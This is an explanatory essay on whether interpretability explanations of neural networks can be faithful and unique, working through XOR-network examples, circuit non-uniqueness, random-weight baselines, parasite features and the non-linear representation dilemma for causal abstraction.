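# Whether explanations of neural networks' internal representations can be faithful and unique, and how to combine several methods

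## What it means to explain a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the computation that the trained network carries out or can work it out just by looking at the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover this computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's methods and describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

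A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a network works that researchers produce after training by recording or altering what happens inside the network. The account may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the network computes. Even if it passes every test researchers run, a competing account may pass the same tests, in which case researchers cannot tell from those tests which is right.

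### Activations and representations

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list is the output. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each slot in the list is a neuron. Today's language models are transformers, in which the layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each component reads the total and adds its result to it. Components called attention heads mostly carry information between positions in the text, while those called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately.

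Activations are raw numbers, and a representation is the pattern in them by which the network encodes something about its input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the representation as h = φ(a), where a stands for the activations and φ is a map, often learned, into coordinates where structure may be easier to see. Researchers need such a map because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Researchers who choose different maps can find different structure in the same activations.

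### What the common methods do

Some methods rely only on observing the network. One of these, input attribution, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For example, a saliency map uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. The result is a claim about which parts of the input matter, but it doesn't explain what the network does with them.

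A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether the model will refuse a request. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable from that layer. Joshi and colleagues argue that decoding refusal from a layer does not show that the layer computes it, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

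A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that takes an activation vector h, rewrites it as a much longer list z with nearly all entries at zero, and then rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the rebuilding step. The squared term penalises bad copies, and the λ term penalises large or numerous non-zero entries. Each entry of z has its own direction in activation space, called a feature, and people or language models label the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Successful training yields a dictionary that copies activations well with few entries. Whether the dictionary also lists the units in which the network itself computes is a further matter. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call this assumption dictionary basis recoverability, and they point out that prominent SAE papers relied on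 it without stating it.

Other methods, such as activation patching, intervene on the network. Researchers run the network on one input, overwrite the activations of some part S, usually with values from a run on a different input, and let the rest of the computation continue. If M measures performance, for example how strongly the model prefers the right answer, then the effect of S is M in the ordinary run minus M in the patched run. A large effect shows that this overwriting matters for this measure on these inputs. To conclude that S is the pathway the network normally uses, researchers must also assume that the patch did not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. Lin and Liu count this among the assumptions that papers leave unstated.

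A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. A common way to find one is to patch connections one at a time and discard those whose effect falls below a threshold. Researchers then test whether the circuit is necessary (disabling it should damage the behaviour) and sufficient (the behaviour should survive when they overwrite everything outside the circuit). Small circuits rarely pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

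Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the output, for example to make a model refuse more often. When it works, the direction can be used to control the behaviour. But as Barez and colleagues note, a direction that steers refusal need not capture everything about how the model encodes refusal, and other structures may have the same effect.

### Plausible and faithful

People can find an explanation convincing for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore separates plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how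 the model made the forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

Usefulness is also a poor test of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation. This argument is persuasive for networks that nobody understands, but weaker when researchers built the mechanism by hand or planted it during training, because they already know part of the answer.

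They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An interpretation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs.

### An interchange intervention by hand

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies the framework of causal abstraction to compare a network precisely with a simpler algorithm. The algorithm describes the network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The basic operation is the interchange intervention, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines as running the model on one input, the base, while setting chosen variables to the values they would have had on another input, the source.

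A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, is enough to illustrate this. Neuron 1 computes n₁ = x₁ + x₂. Neuron 2 computes n₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. The output is n₁ − 2n₂, and an output above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| x₁, x₂ | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, a function known as XOR. A candidate algorithm has two steps. The first sets a variable A to 1 if both inputs are on, and to 0 otherwise. The second returns 1 if at least one input is on and A is 0, and returns 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that the activation of neuron 2 represents A. This assignment of activations to variables is called the alignment map.

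Suppose the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1). In the network, n₁ keeps its base value of 1, n₂ takes its source value of 1, and the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. In the algorithm, A takes its source value of 1, so step two returns 0. The two agree, and the agreement is informative because both would have returned 1 without the swap.

Four possible bases and four possible sources make sixteen pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. In the example, they agree on all sixteen pairs, so IIA is 1. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define IIA over all pairs, though for larger networks researchers estimate it from a random sample. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how close an algorithm comes to abstracting a network.

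Now suppose instead that neuron 1 holds A. A probe could decode A from neuron 1 without error, since n₁ equals 2 exactly when both inputs are on. But if we swap n₁ and leave n₂ alone, the network and the algorithm agree on only 6 of the 16 pairs, so the network does not use neuron 1 the way the algorithm uses A.

The failure of a different algorithm can be harder to detect. This one keeps A in neuron 2 but changes step two. It returns 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if both are off. It uses A only if both are on, returning 1 if A is 0 and 0 if A is 1. On ordinary inputs this algorithm also computes XOR. Under swaps it agrees with the network on 14 of 16 pairs, failing only when the source is (1, 1) and the base has exactly one input on. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but these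 two algorithms make the same predictions on ordinary inputs and reason differently.

### When a task has one answer

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the matter of uniqueness into a definition. They take their title from a study in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show responses to human emotions, and their worry is that methods also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. On their account an explanatory task has three parts:

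- a distribution µ over the questions that the explanation should answer about the network, including questions about interventions;
- a class E of allowed explanations, such as linear probes, subgraphs or small algorithms;
- an error measure D, which compares the explanation's answer with the true one.

Write C for the network together with the inputs of interest, q(C) for the true answer to question q, and Sₑ(q) for the answer that follows from explanation e. The expected error of e is then

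L(e) = E[ D( q(C), Sₑ(q) ) ], with q drawn from µ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class minimises L, up to symmetries agreed on beforehand, which might include exchanging the labels 0 and 1 throughout an algorithm. Familiar methods fit this scheme. For a probe, the class contains small classifiers and the error is classification loss. For a circuit, the class contains subgraphs, the questions are about the output when parts of the network are disabled, and the error is the distance between two output distributions.

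Suppose each question in the XOR example is whether a swap at the location given in an explanation has the predicted effect, and a wrong prediction scores 1. Expected error is then 1 − IIA. The three candidates have errors of 0, 10/16 and 2/16, so the task is identifiable. If the questions cover only ordinary runs, without swaps, all three candidates have zero error and the task is no longer identifiable, even though the network and the candidates are the same.

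Enlarging the class can also create a tie. If a variable may occupy both neurons, "work out XOR, then return it" also scores a perfect IIA. Identifiability therefore depends on the task as well as the network. Méloux and colleagues hold that a network has no single correct explanation until someone fixes the three parts, but that the best explanation is then an objective matter. More varied questions distinguish more rival explanations but require more experiments, and a richer class can fit the network better but leave more candidates tied.

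The formula also separates three ideas that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness depends on how small L(e) is, and uniqueness on how many explanations reach the minimum. Plausibility enters the formula only if the researcher restricts the class to explanations that people can follow.

### Rival explanations and compatible ones

Two explanations can fit a network equally well without conflicting. "Work out XOR, then return it" and the algorithm that passes through A are both true of the small network, and the second gives more detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) generalizes this point. An interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level yields a different interpretation, and at the most detailed level a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. We therefore cannot expect one explanation to hold across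 all levels.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplify in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations with different goals or levels of detail can coexist. Redundancy in a network makes real conflicts likely. If either of two pathways suffices for a behaviour, two circuits that each contain only one of them will both pass the sufficiency test. The same researchers counted tens of thousands of competing explanations in small XOR networks, but it is disputed whether this is a problem.

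*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the choice of explanation affects whether a model seems biased. The model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor, and it picks the masculine. Suppose that one neuron drives this choice, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is arguably biased. Or it might detect men, in which case its role in the choice implies no bias. Both explanations fit every training example, so deciding between them requires sentences in which only one of the two properties is present, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

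Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible theories equally well. Méloux and colleagues borrow an example from classical mechanics. The Lagrangian formulation describes a system by its positions and velocities, while the Hamiltonian formulation uses positions and momenta. In their view, the two posit different underlying entities, yet both predict the same result for every experiment. Researchers who study a neural network have an advantage over physicists because they can read and overwrite any activation. They still have to decide which of the countless possible interventions to include in a test, and how much of the network a simpler explanation may leave out.

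## An XOR network with tens of thousands of valid explanations

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every candidate explanation of it and count how many meet the field's existing acceptance criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks they had trained on logical functions such as XOR. They searched exhaustively and counted only perfect scores, so the result can't be due to a search that missed the right answer or a lenient pass mark.

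### Two formulas for XOR

One way to compute XOR is to check for "x₁ but not x₂" and for "x₂ but not x₁", and return 1 if either check succeeds. Another is to check that at least one input is on (OR) and that the inputs are not both on (NAND), and return 1 if both checks succeed.

| x₁, x₂ | x₁ but not x₂ | x₂ but not x₁ | OR of these | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ NAND x₂ | AND of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
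| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The results match on every row although the intermediate steps differ. We might expect that opening the machine would settle which formula it follows, but *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives a network for which it does not. The network has three hidden units. On the four possible inputs, h₁ copies x₁, h₂ copies x₂, and h₃ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is 1 when

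h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ > ½

We can group the left side as (h₁ − h₃) + (h₂ − h₃). The brackets then equal "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and the output unit returns 1 if either bracket is 1, so it is an OR gate. We can also add 1 to both sides and write the condition as (h₁ + h₂ − h₃) + (1 − h₃) > 1½. The brackets are now OR and NAND, and the sum passes 1½ only if both are 1, so the output unit is an AND gate.

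The two readings disagree even though we know every weight in this network, and intervening on the hidden units does not resolve the disagreement. We can force the three units into each of their eight on-off combinations, including those that no input produces. If we count a bracket as 1 when it exceeds ½ and as 0 otherwise, both readings predict the right output all eight times.

The post concludes that whether a true mechanism exists is subjective. From this example, it seems safer to conclude only that the answer depends on which combinations of units researchers accept as variables. A researcher who wants each variable to sit in a single unit would reject both readings, because no single hidden unit computes OR or "x₁ but not x₂".

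### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

Méloux, Portet and colleagues divide the field's methods into two strategies. In one, called "where-then-what", researchers first search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then try to determine what the circuit computes.

The example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. That makes 18 connections, and keeping or dropping each one gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 candidate circuits, few enough for a computer to try them all. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which a circuit's output differs from the behaviour under study. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits with zero error.

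The next step is to interpret each circuit as an arrangement of logic gates. A mapping does this by translating each unit's activations into 0s and 1s and assigning the unit a gate. The mapping is consistent if, on every input, each unit's translated activation equals its gate's output for the translated activations of the units that feed into it. The perfect circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

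One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because the choices for each unit multiply. A unit's activations are continuous, so we have to choose a cutoff between logical 0 and logical 1. If the activations are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on the four inputs, the cutoff can go in any of the three gaps, and each choice gives the unit a different truth table. Consistency with neighbouring units rules out some of these but not necessarily all. Gates can also be ambiguous. In the hand-built network above, "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁" are never both 1, so on ordinary inputs we could call the output unit an OR gate or an XOR gate. If each of six units had three acceptable readings, independent of one another, the circuit would have 3⁶ = 729 interpretations.

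This also means that the 45,543 interpretations include fewer deep disagreements about the network than the total suggests. Two interpretations that differ only in what a gate would do with an input combination that never arises are nearly the same, and an intervention that forces the combination could decide between them. The differences among the 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, since each circuit is a different claim about which parts of the network produce the behaviour.

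### Positing an algorithm and then locating it

In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers first write down a candidate algorithm with its intermediate variables. They then propose a place in the network for each variable, such as a group of units, and test the mapping with interchange interventions. The mapping is perfect if interchange intervention accuracy is 1. Because this strategy uses causal abstraction as its standard, it tests what happens inside the network more directly than a circuit search that looks only at outputs.

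Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, where "minimal" means having no unnecessary units. At least one of the algorithms therefore had 80 or more such mappings. The total is much lower than the circuit search's 45,543, but the difference is little evidence about which strategy is better, because the circuit search allowed any consistent arrangement of gates, while the mapping search considered only two algorithms chosen in advance.

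A researcher may be unsure which algorithm the network runs, or may be confident about the algorithm but unsure where in the network it runs. Uncertainty about the location would matter to anyone who wanted to edit or monitor one step of the computation, because a perfect score for one location doesn't rule out the others.

### What changes the number of explanations

The researchers repeated the count on networks with different layer widths. The number of valid explanations rose steeply under both strategies.

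| Units per hidden layer | Median count, circuit first | Median count, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Because the task is so simple, a wider network has many spare units, which provide more ways to build a circuit that works. Training one network on several logical functions at once lowered the count, plausibly because a network with more to compute has less room for redundancy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues also varied the noise in training and the loss cutoff, which is the level of error at which training stops, but neither adjustment eliminated non-uniqueness.

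They also trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits in just part of the network. So networks can have many valid circuits even when their inputs aren't limited to four possibilities, although a digit classifier is still a very small network by current standards.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later paper, studies more systematically when equivalent circuits arise by training small networks on Boolean tasks while varying architecture and training. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits. This fits the drop that Méloux, Portet and colleagues saw when a network had several functions to learn. Methods that push a network towards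 sparsity, such as penalising large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, which is disappointing because sparsity is an obvious thing to try when training networks to have a single explanation.

In a replication on an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two units, *How far can observation take us* compares a network trained on noisy inputs with one trained on almost clean inputs. The results suggest why noise is not a simple remedy. In the noisily trained network, the two best circuits remained practically tied, even on noisy test inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10). In the other network the circuits differed more, but one was more robust to noise and another did better far from the training inputs, so the tests gave no consistent ranking. The post's tentative explanation is that without noise, training constrains the network only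 near the four standard inputs, and its behaviour elsewhere reflects accidents of optimisation.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Choosing the simplest explanation does not always leave only one. Scientists often choose between theories by simplicity, and interpretability researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to understand. But the 159 mappings in the original data were all minimal, and the replication found ties even when it chose the circuit with the fewest connections. Two perfect circuits could use the same units and the same number of connections but wire the units together differently.

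"Simplest" also has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrate them with a network of six components. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The network XORs all six outputs and returns x₂, because the matching pairs cancel out. In this example, a circuit is faithful only if it returns x₂ on every input.

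| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components. The first copies x₂, while the second mixes x₁ into x₂ and then cancels x₁. Swapping v₂ for its duplicate v₃, v₄ for v₅, or both gives three more subset-minimal circuits. Only the strictest requirement leaves a single answer, and a search that removes components cannot get from {v₂, v₄} to {v₁}. Many circuit-discovery methods search this way, so the problem also arises in practice. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeating such a search until no single component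 can be removed guarantees local minimality, but in their example the locally minimal circuit still has two superfluous components.

Even the strictest requirement sometimes fails. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues describe a network with one input, X, and two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy X. The output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} each reproduce the output perfectly with one component, so minimality doesn't determine which to choose.

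Interventions on single components rule out both {A} and {B}. Suppose X is 1 and we force A to 0. The full network still returns 1, because B is on, but the circuit {A} returns 0. The circuit {B} likewise fails when we force B to 0. Only {A, B} correctly predicts the result of every such intervention. A researcher who preferred the smallest circuit would have rejected the only one that includes the redundancy. The example favours intervention, though, because its designers knew in advance which interventions would separate the pathways.

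Simplicity does sometimes pick out one circuit in a realistic network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to a grammatical task. They searched GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads, and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. In each of the five, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set had three heads.

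This is evidence for the simplicity reply, but the result depends on a threshold for how often the swapped-in heads must carry the answer. At a threshold of 0.95, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A preference for the smallest circuit can therefore give a unique answer that changes when researchers adjust the threshold slightly. It also identifies only where the computation happens, which leaves open what algorithm the chosen heads use.

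### Using stricter causal tests

Another reply, which is partly right, is that the criteria are too weak and that better causal tests would eliminate the surplus. He and colleagues built a recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other, and a simple chain of units with the same input-output behaviour at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read that output can't tell the two apart, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches the same odds after about four.

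Better tests of explanations for the XOR networks must go beyond interchange interventions, since the 159 mappings had already passed those with perfect scores. *Comparing across possible worlds*, from the same series of posts as the small replication, tries a wider set of tests. It treats a circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, and transplants activations between runs on a clean input and a corrupted one. This gives scores for the usual sufficiency and necessity, and also for completeness and independence. Completeness is low if a clean environment can restore the behaviour without the circuit's contribution. Independence is low if corrupting the environment disrupts the behaviour even though the circuit is clean.

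Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Completeness and independence distinguished between circuits better, and the same set of units scored highest on both. But that set could still be wired in several ways, all of which tied on all four scores, so the stricter tests identified the units but not their connections. This is the best result for causal testing on these small networks, and it comes from a single tiny network in which the researchers could score every candidate.

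Tests can also have the opposite problem and accept an explanation that is wrong by construction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about an English language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. An added neuron registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model does not use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

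Suppose a researcher looks for a variable that does this, using an alignment map that can rotate the activation space. The map can include a direction halfway between the useless neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. When the researcher swaps the value along this combined direction, a difference in gender between the two sentences shifts the activation along the number direction, and the verb changes. The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb, although the connection exists only in the map. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

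They also found parasite features in language models when they trained linear alignment maps for syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps. With maps of unlimited power, any network can match any algorithm. If some of the explanations that pass an interchange test are artefacts of the map, they are false, and we should find and remove them before counting the rest. Whether this would leave only one explanation is unknown. In the hand-built XOR network at the start, neither reading relies on an unused unit, and both still pass.

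### Expecting the problem to disappear in larger networks

Tiny networks may also be misleading, and a large model trained on a hard task may have only one way of doing it. The experiments on small networks cannot settle this. Widening the layers increased the number of explanations, while giving the network more to learn reduced it. A modern language model is much wider than five units and has much more to learn than a few logic gates, and nobody can extrapolate from these experiments which effect dominates.

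Evidence suggests that language models also have multiple valid explanations, at least for circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of this in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes circuits that perform well on common benchmarks but share very little structure. He and colleagues' models with one sufficient pair of heads show that the smallest set of heads is unique, but not how many larger sets would pass, so they are not a counterexample.

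The non-uniqueness in the Pythia models may be milder, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats its circuits as interchangeable members of one class, with different structures but the same function. A researcher could then use any member of the class to learn what the model computes, but not to decide which connections to edit. The ambiguity is greater in the XOR networks, because the surviving explanations differ in the algorithm they describe as well as in where they locate it.

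## Explanations that fit networks with random weights

Some methods give convincing explanations even of networks with random weights, which, unlike the XOR networks, have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues list such cases for saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction.

A network has random weights before training starts. It already transforms its input, but it has not adapted to any task, so an explanation of what it has learned cannot be faithful. If a method still produces such an explanation, a similar explanation of a trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned until researchers show that it fits the trained network better than a random one.

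### A dead salmon and a random language model

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict emotional situations.

The statistical error was that the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests it ran. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 false positives.

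Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. Then they looked for sentiment, meaning whether the review was positive or negative. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training data.

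These two findings probably have different causes. With many components in many layers, the correlations could have arisen by chance, as in the salmon study. The probe's success on unseen sentences is harder to explain by chance. It probably succeeds because a random network still passes on information about its input. The network gives each word a random vector, but the same word starts from the same vector every time, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words were in it. A probe can then learn to associate the direction for "awful" with bad reviews.

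If so, the probe correctly shows that sentiment can be decoded from the activations, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network computed it. The analogy with the salmon is imperfect here, because a dead fish's brain holds no information about the photographs. Méloux and colleagues themselves think the field's problems are more fundamental than a missing correction for multiple tests.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

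The obvious remedy is a null baseline, which means applying the same method where there is nothing to find. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour. They apply the method to the trained network and to B copies of it with fresh random weights, and then compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

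A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network had to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level, because a single tie would have raised p to 2/21, or about 0.095.

The sentiment probes were trained on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than over a baseline that always picks the most common label. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. Its final layers clearly beat the random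 networks, so some findings do pass the test.

The sentiment result does not show that BERT learns nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and twenty random networks are too few for a strong test. Individual words are also strong clues to whether a review is positive, so a random network that preserves the words is a demanding baseline for this task. The test also has to be repeated for each layer, which raises the chance of a false positive, as in the salmon study. Testing all twelve layers of BERT with the simplest correction for this would require at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

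What the test measures also depends on what the researchers randomise. In the place-name experiment they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so the test measured what those layers added to the information already in the word vectors. Researchers can instead keep the network and shuffle the labels. That would detect a probe that had found a pattern in noise, but if the random BERT really does carry traces of the words, its sentiment probe would pass this test.

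Méloux and colleagues consider a comparison with random networks effective but call it a very low bar. All 159 mappings of the XOR network scored perfectly in a trained network, so showing that they score lower in a random network would not help anyone choose between them.

### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

This concern predates the salmon comparison. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's weights. A map that highlights a bird's outline is not evidence that the model recognises birds by their shape if a randomised model yields a similar map. Probing studies by Conneau and colleagues (2018) and Hewitt and Manning (2019) also recovered linguistic information from randomised representations with surprisingly high accuracy.

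The same doubt applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Méloux and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found components that seemed interpretable. If a random transformer preserves information about which words it received, an SAE may find features that respond to related words. The labels for those features will make sense even though they describe the text rather than anything the transformer learned.

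Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which random SAE baselines matched fully trained SAEs on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to predict a concept, and on causal editing, which tests whether changing features changes the model's output as intended. Good scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that a trained SAE has found the network's own units. Madsen and colleagues add that SAEs trained from different random seeds produce different features. They work for Guide Labs, which builds models designed to be interpretable, so they have an interest in the failings of SAEs.

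### Any algorithm fits if the map is free enough

Causal abstraction can have the same problem, even though it tests whether the network uses the information. An interchange intervention depends on an alignment map, and a powerful map can produce the right output by itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this goes. In their setting, the map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. Researchers make the swap in these coordinates and translate the result back into activations. The map must be reversible but can otherwise be as complicated as we like. The theorem is that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, under five assumptions:

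- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- From every layer, the network can reach every output. For each output, some setting of the activations makes the network choose it without a tie.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
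- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1 if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs in the small networks they trained and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

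### The proof as a lookup table

We can illustrate the proof with an XOR network that has a layer where each of the four inputs produces different activations. We number these four states 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). The map replaces each state with two coordinates, u and v, both equal to the state's number. Ordinary runs therefore produce only the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). We let u represent the algorithm's variable A. Since u identifies the input, we can determine A from it however A is defined.

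An interchange intervention takes u from the source and v from the base. If the source is (1, 1) and the base is (1, 0), the result is the pair (4, 3), which no ordinary run produces. The map has to translate this pair back into activations, and nothing about the network determines which ones. But we can identify both the source and the base from the pair, so we can work out what the algorithm would return and pick activations that make the network return the same thing.

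The table does this for two algorithms. In the first, from the earlier hand-worked example, A is 1 when both inputs are on, and the algorithm returns 1 if at least one input is on and A is 0. In the second, A copies x₁, and the algorithm returns 1 if A differs from x₂.

| Pair (u, v) | Source | Base | Output needed if A means "both on" | Output needed if A copies x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
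| (4, 3) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is an ordinary run, which the network already gets right. The other rows are four of the twelve mixed pairs. After we choose suitable activations for all twelve, the first algorithm agrees with the network on all sixteen pairs. We can make the second algorithm agree instead by filling in the table differently, without changing the network.

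Because the map is reversible, each mixed pair needs its own activations, distinct from the four states that occur in ordinary runs. If some activations clearly lead to an output of 1, so do infinitely many others that differ from them only slightly, so there are enough to choose from. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The theorem assumes that the network keeps all information about its input, including information it does not use. If a network discards information, some algorithms cannot be fitted to it, however powerful the map. For example, the hand-built XOR network with two neurons, used earlier to illustrate interchange interventions, gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations. When the base is (0, 0), the second algorithm predicts 1 for the source (1, 0) and 0 for the source (0, 1), so no map can fit it to that layer.

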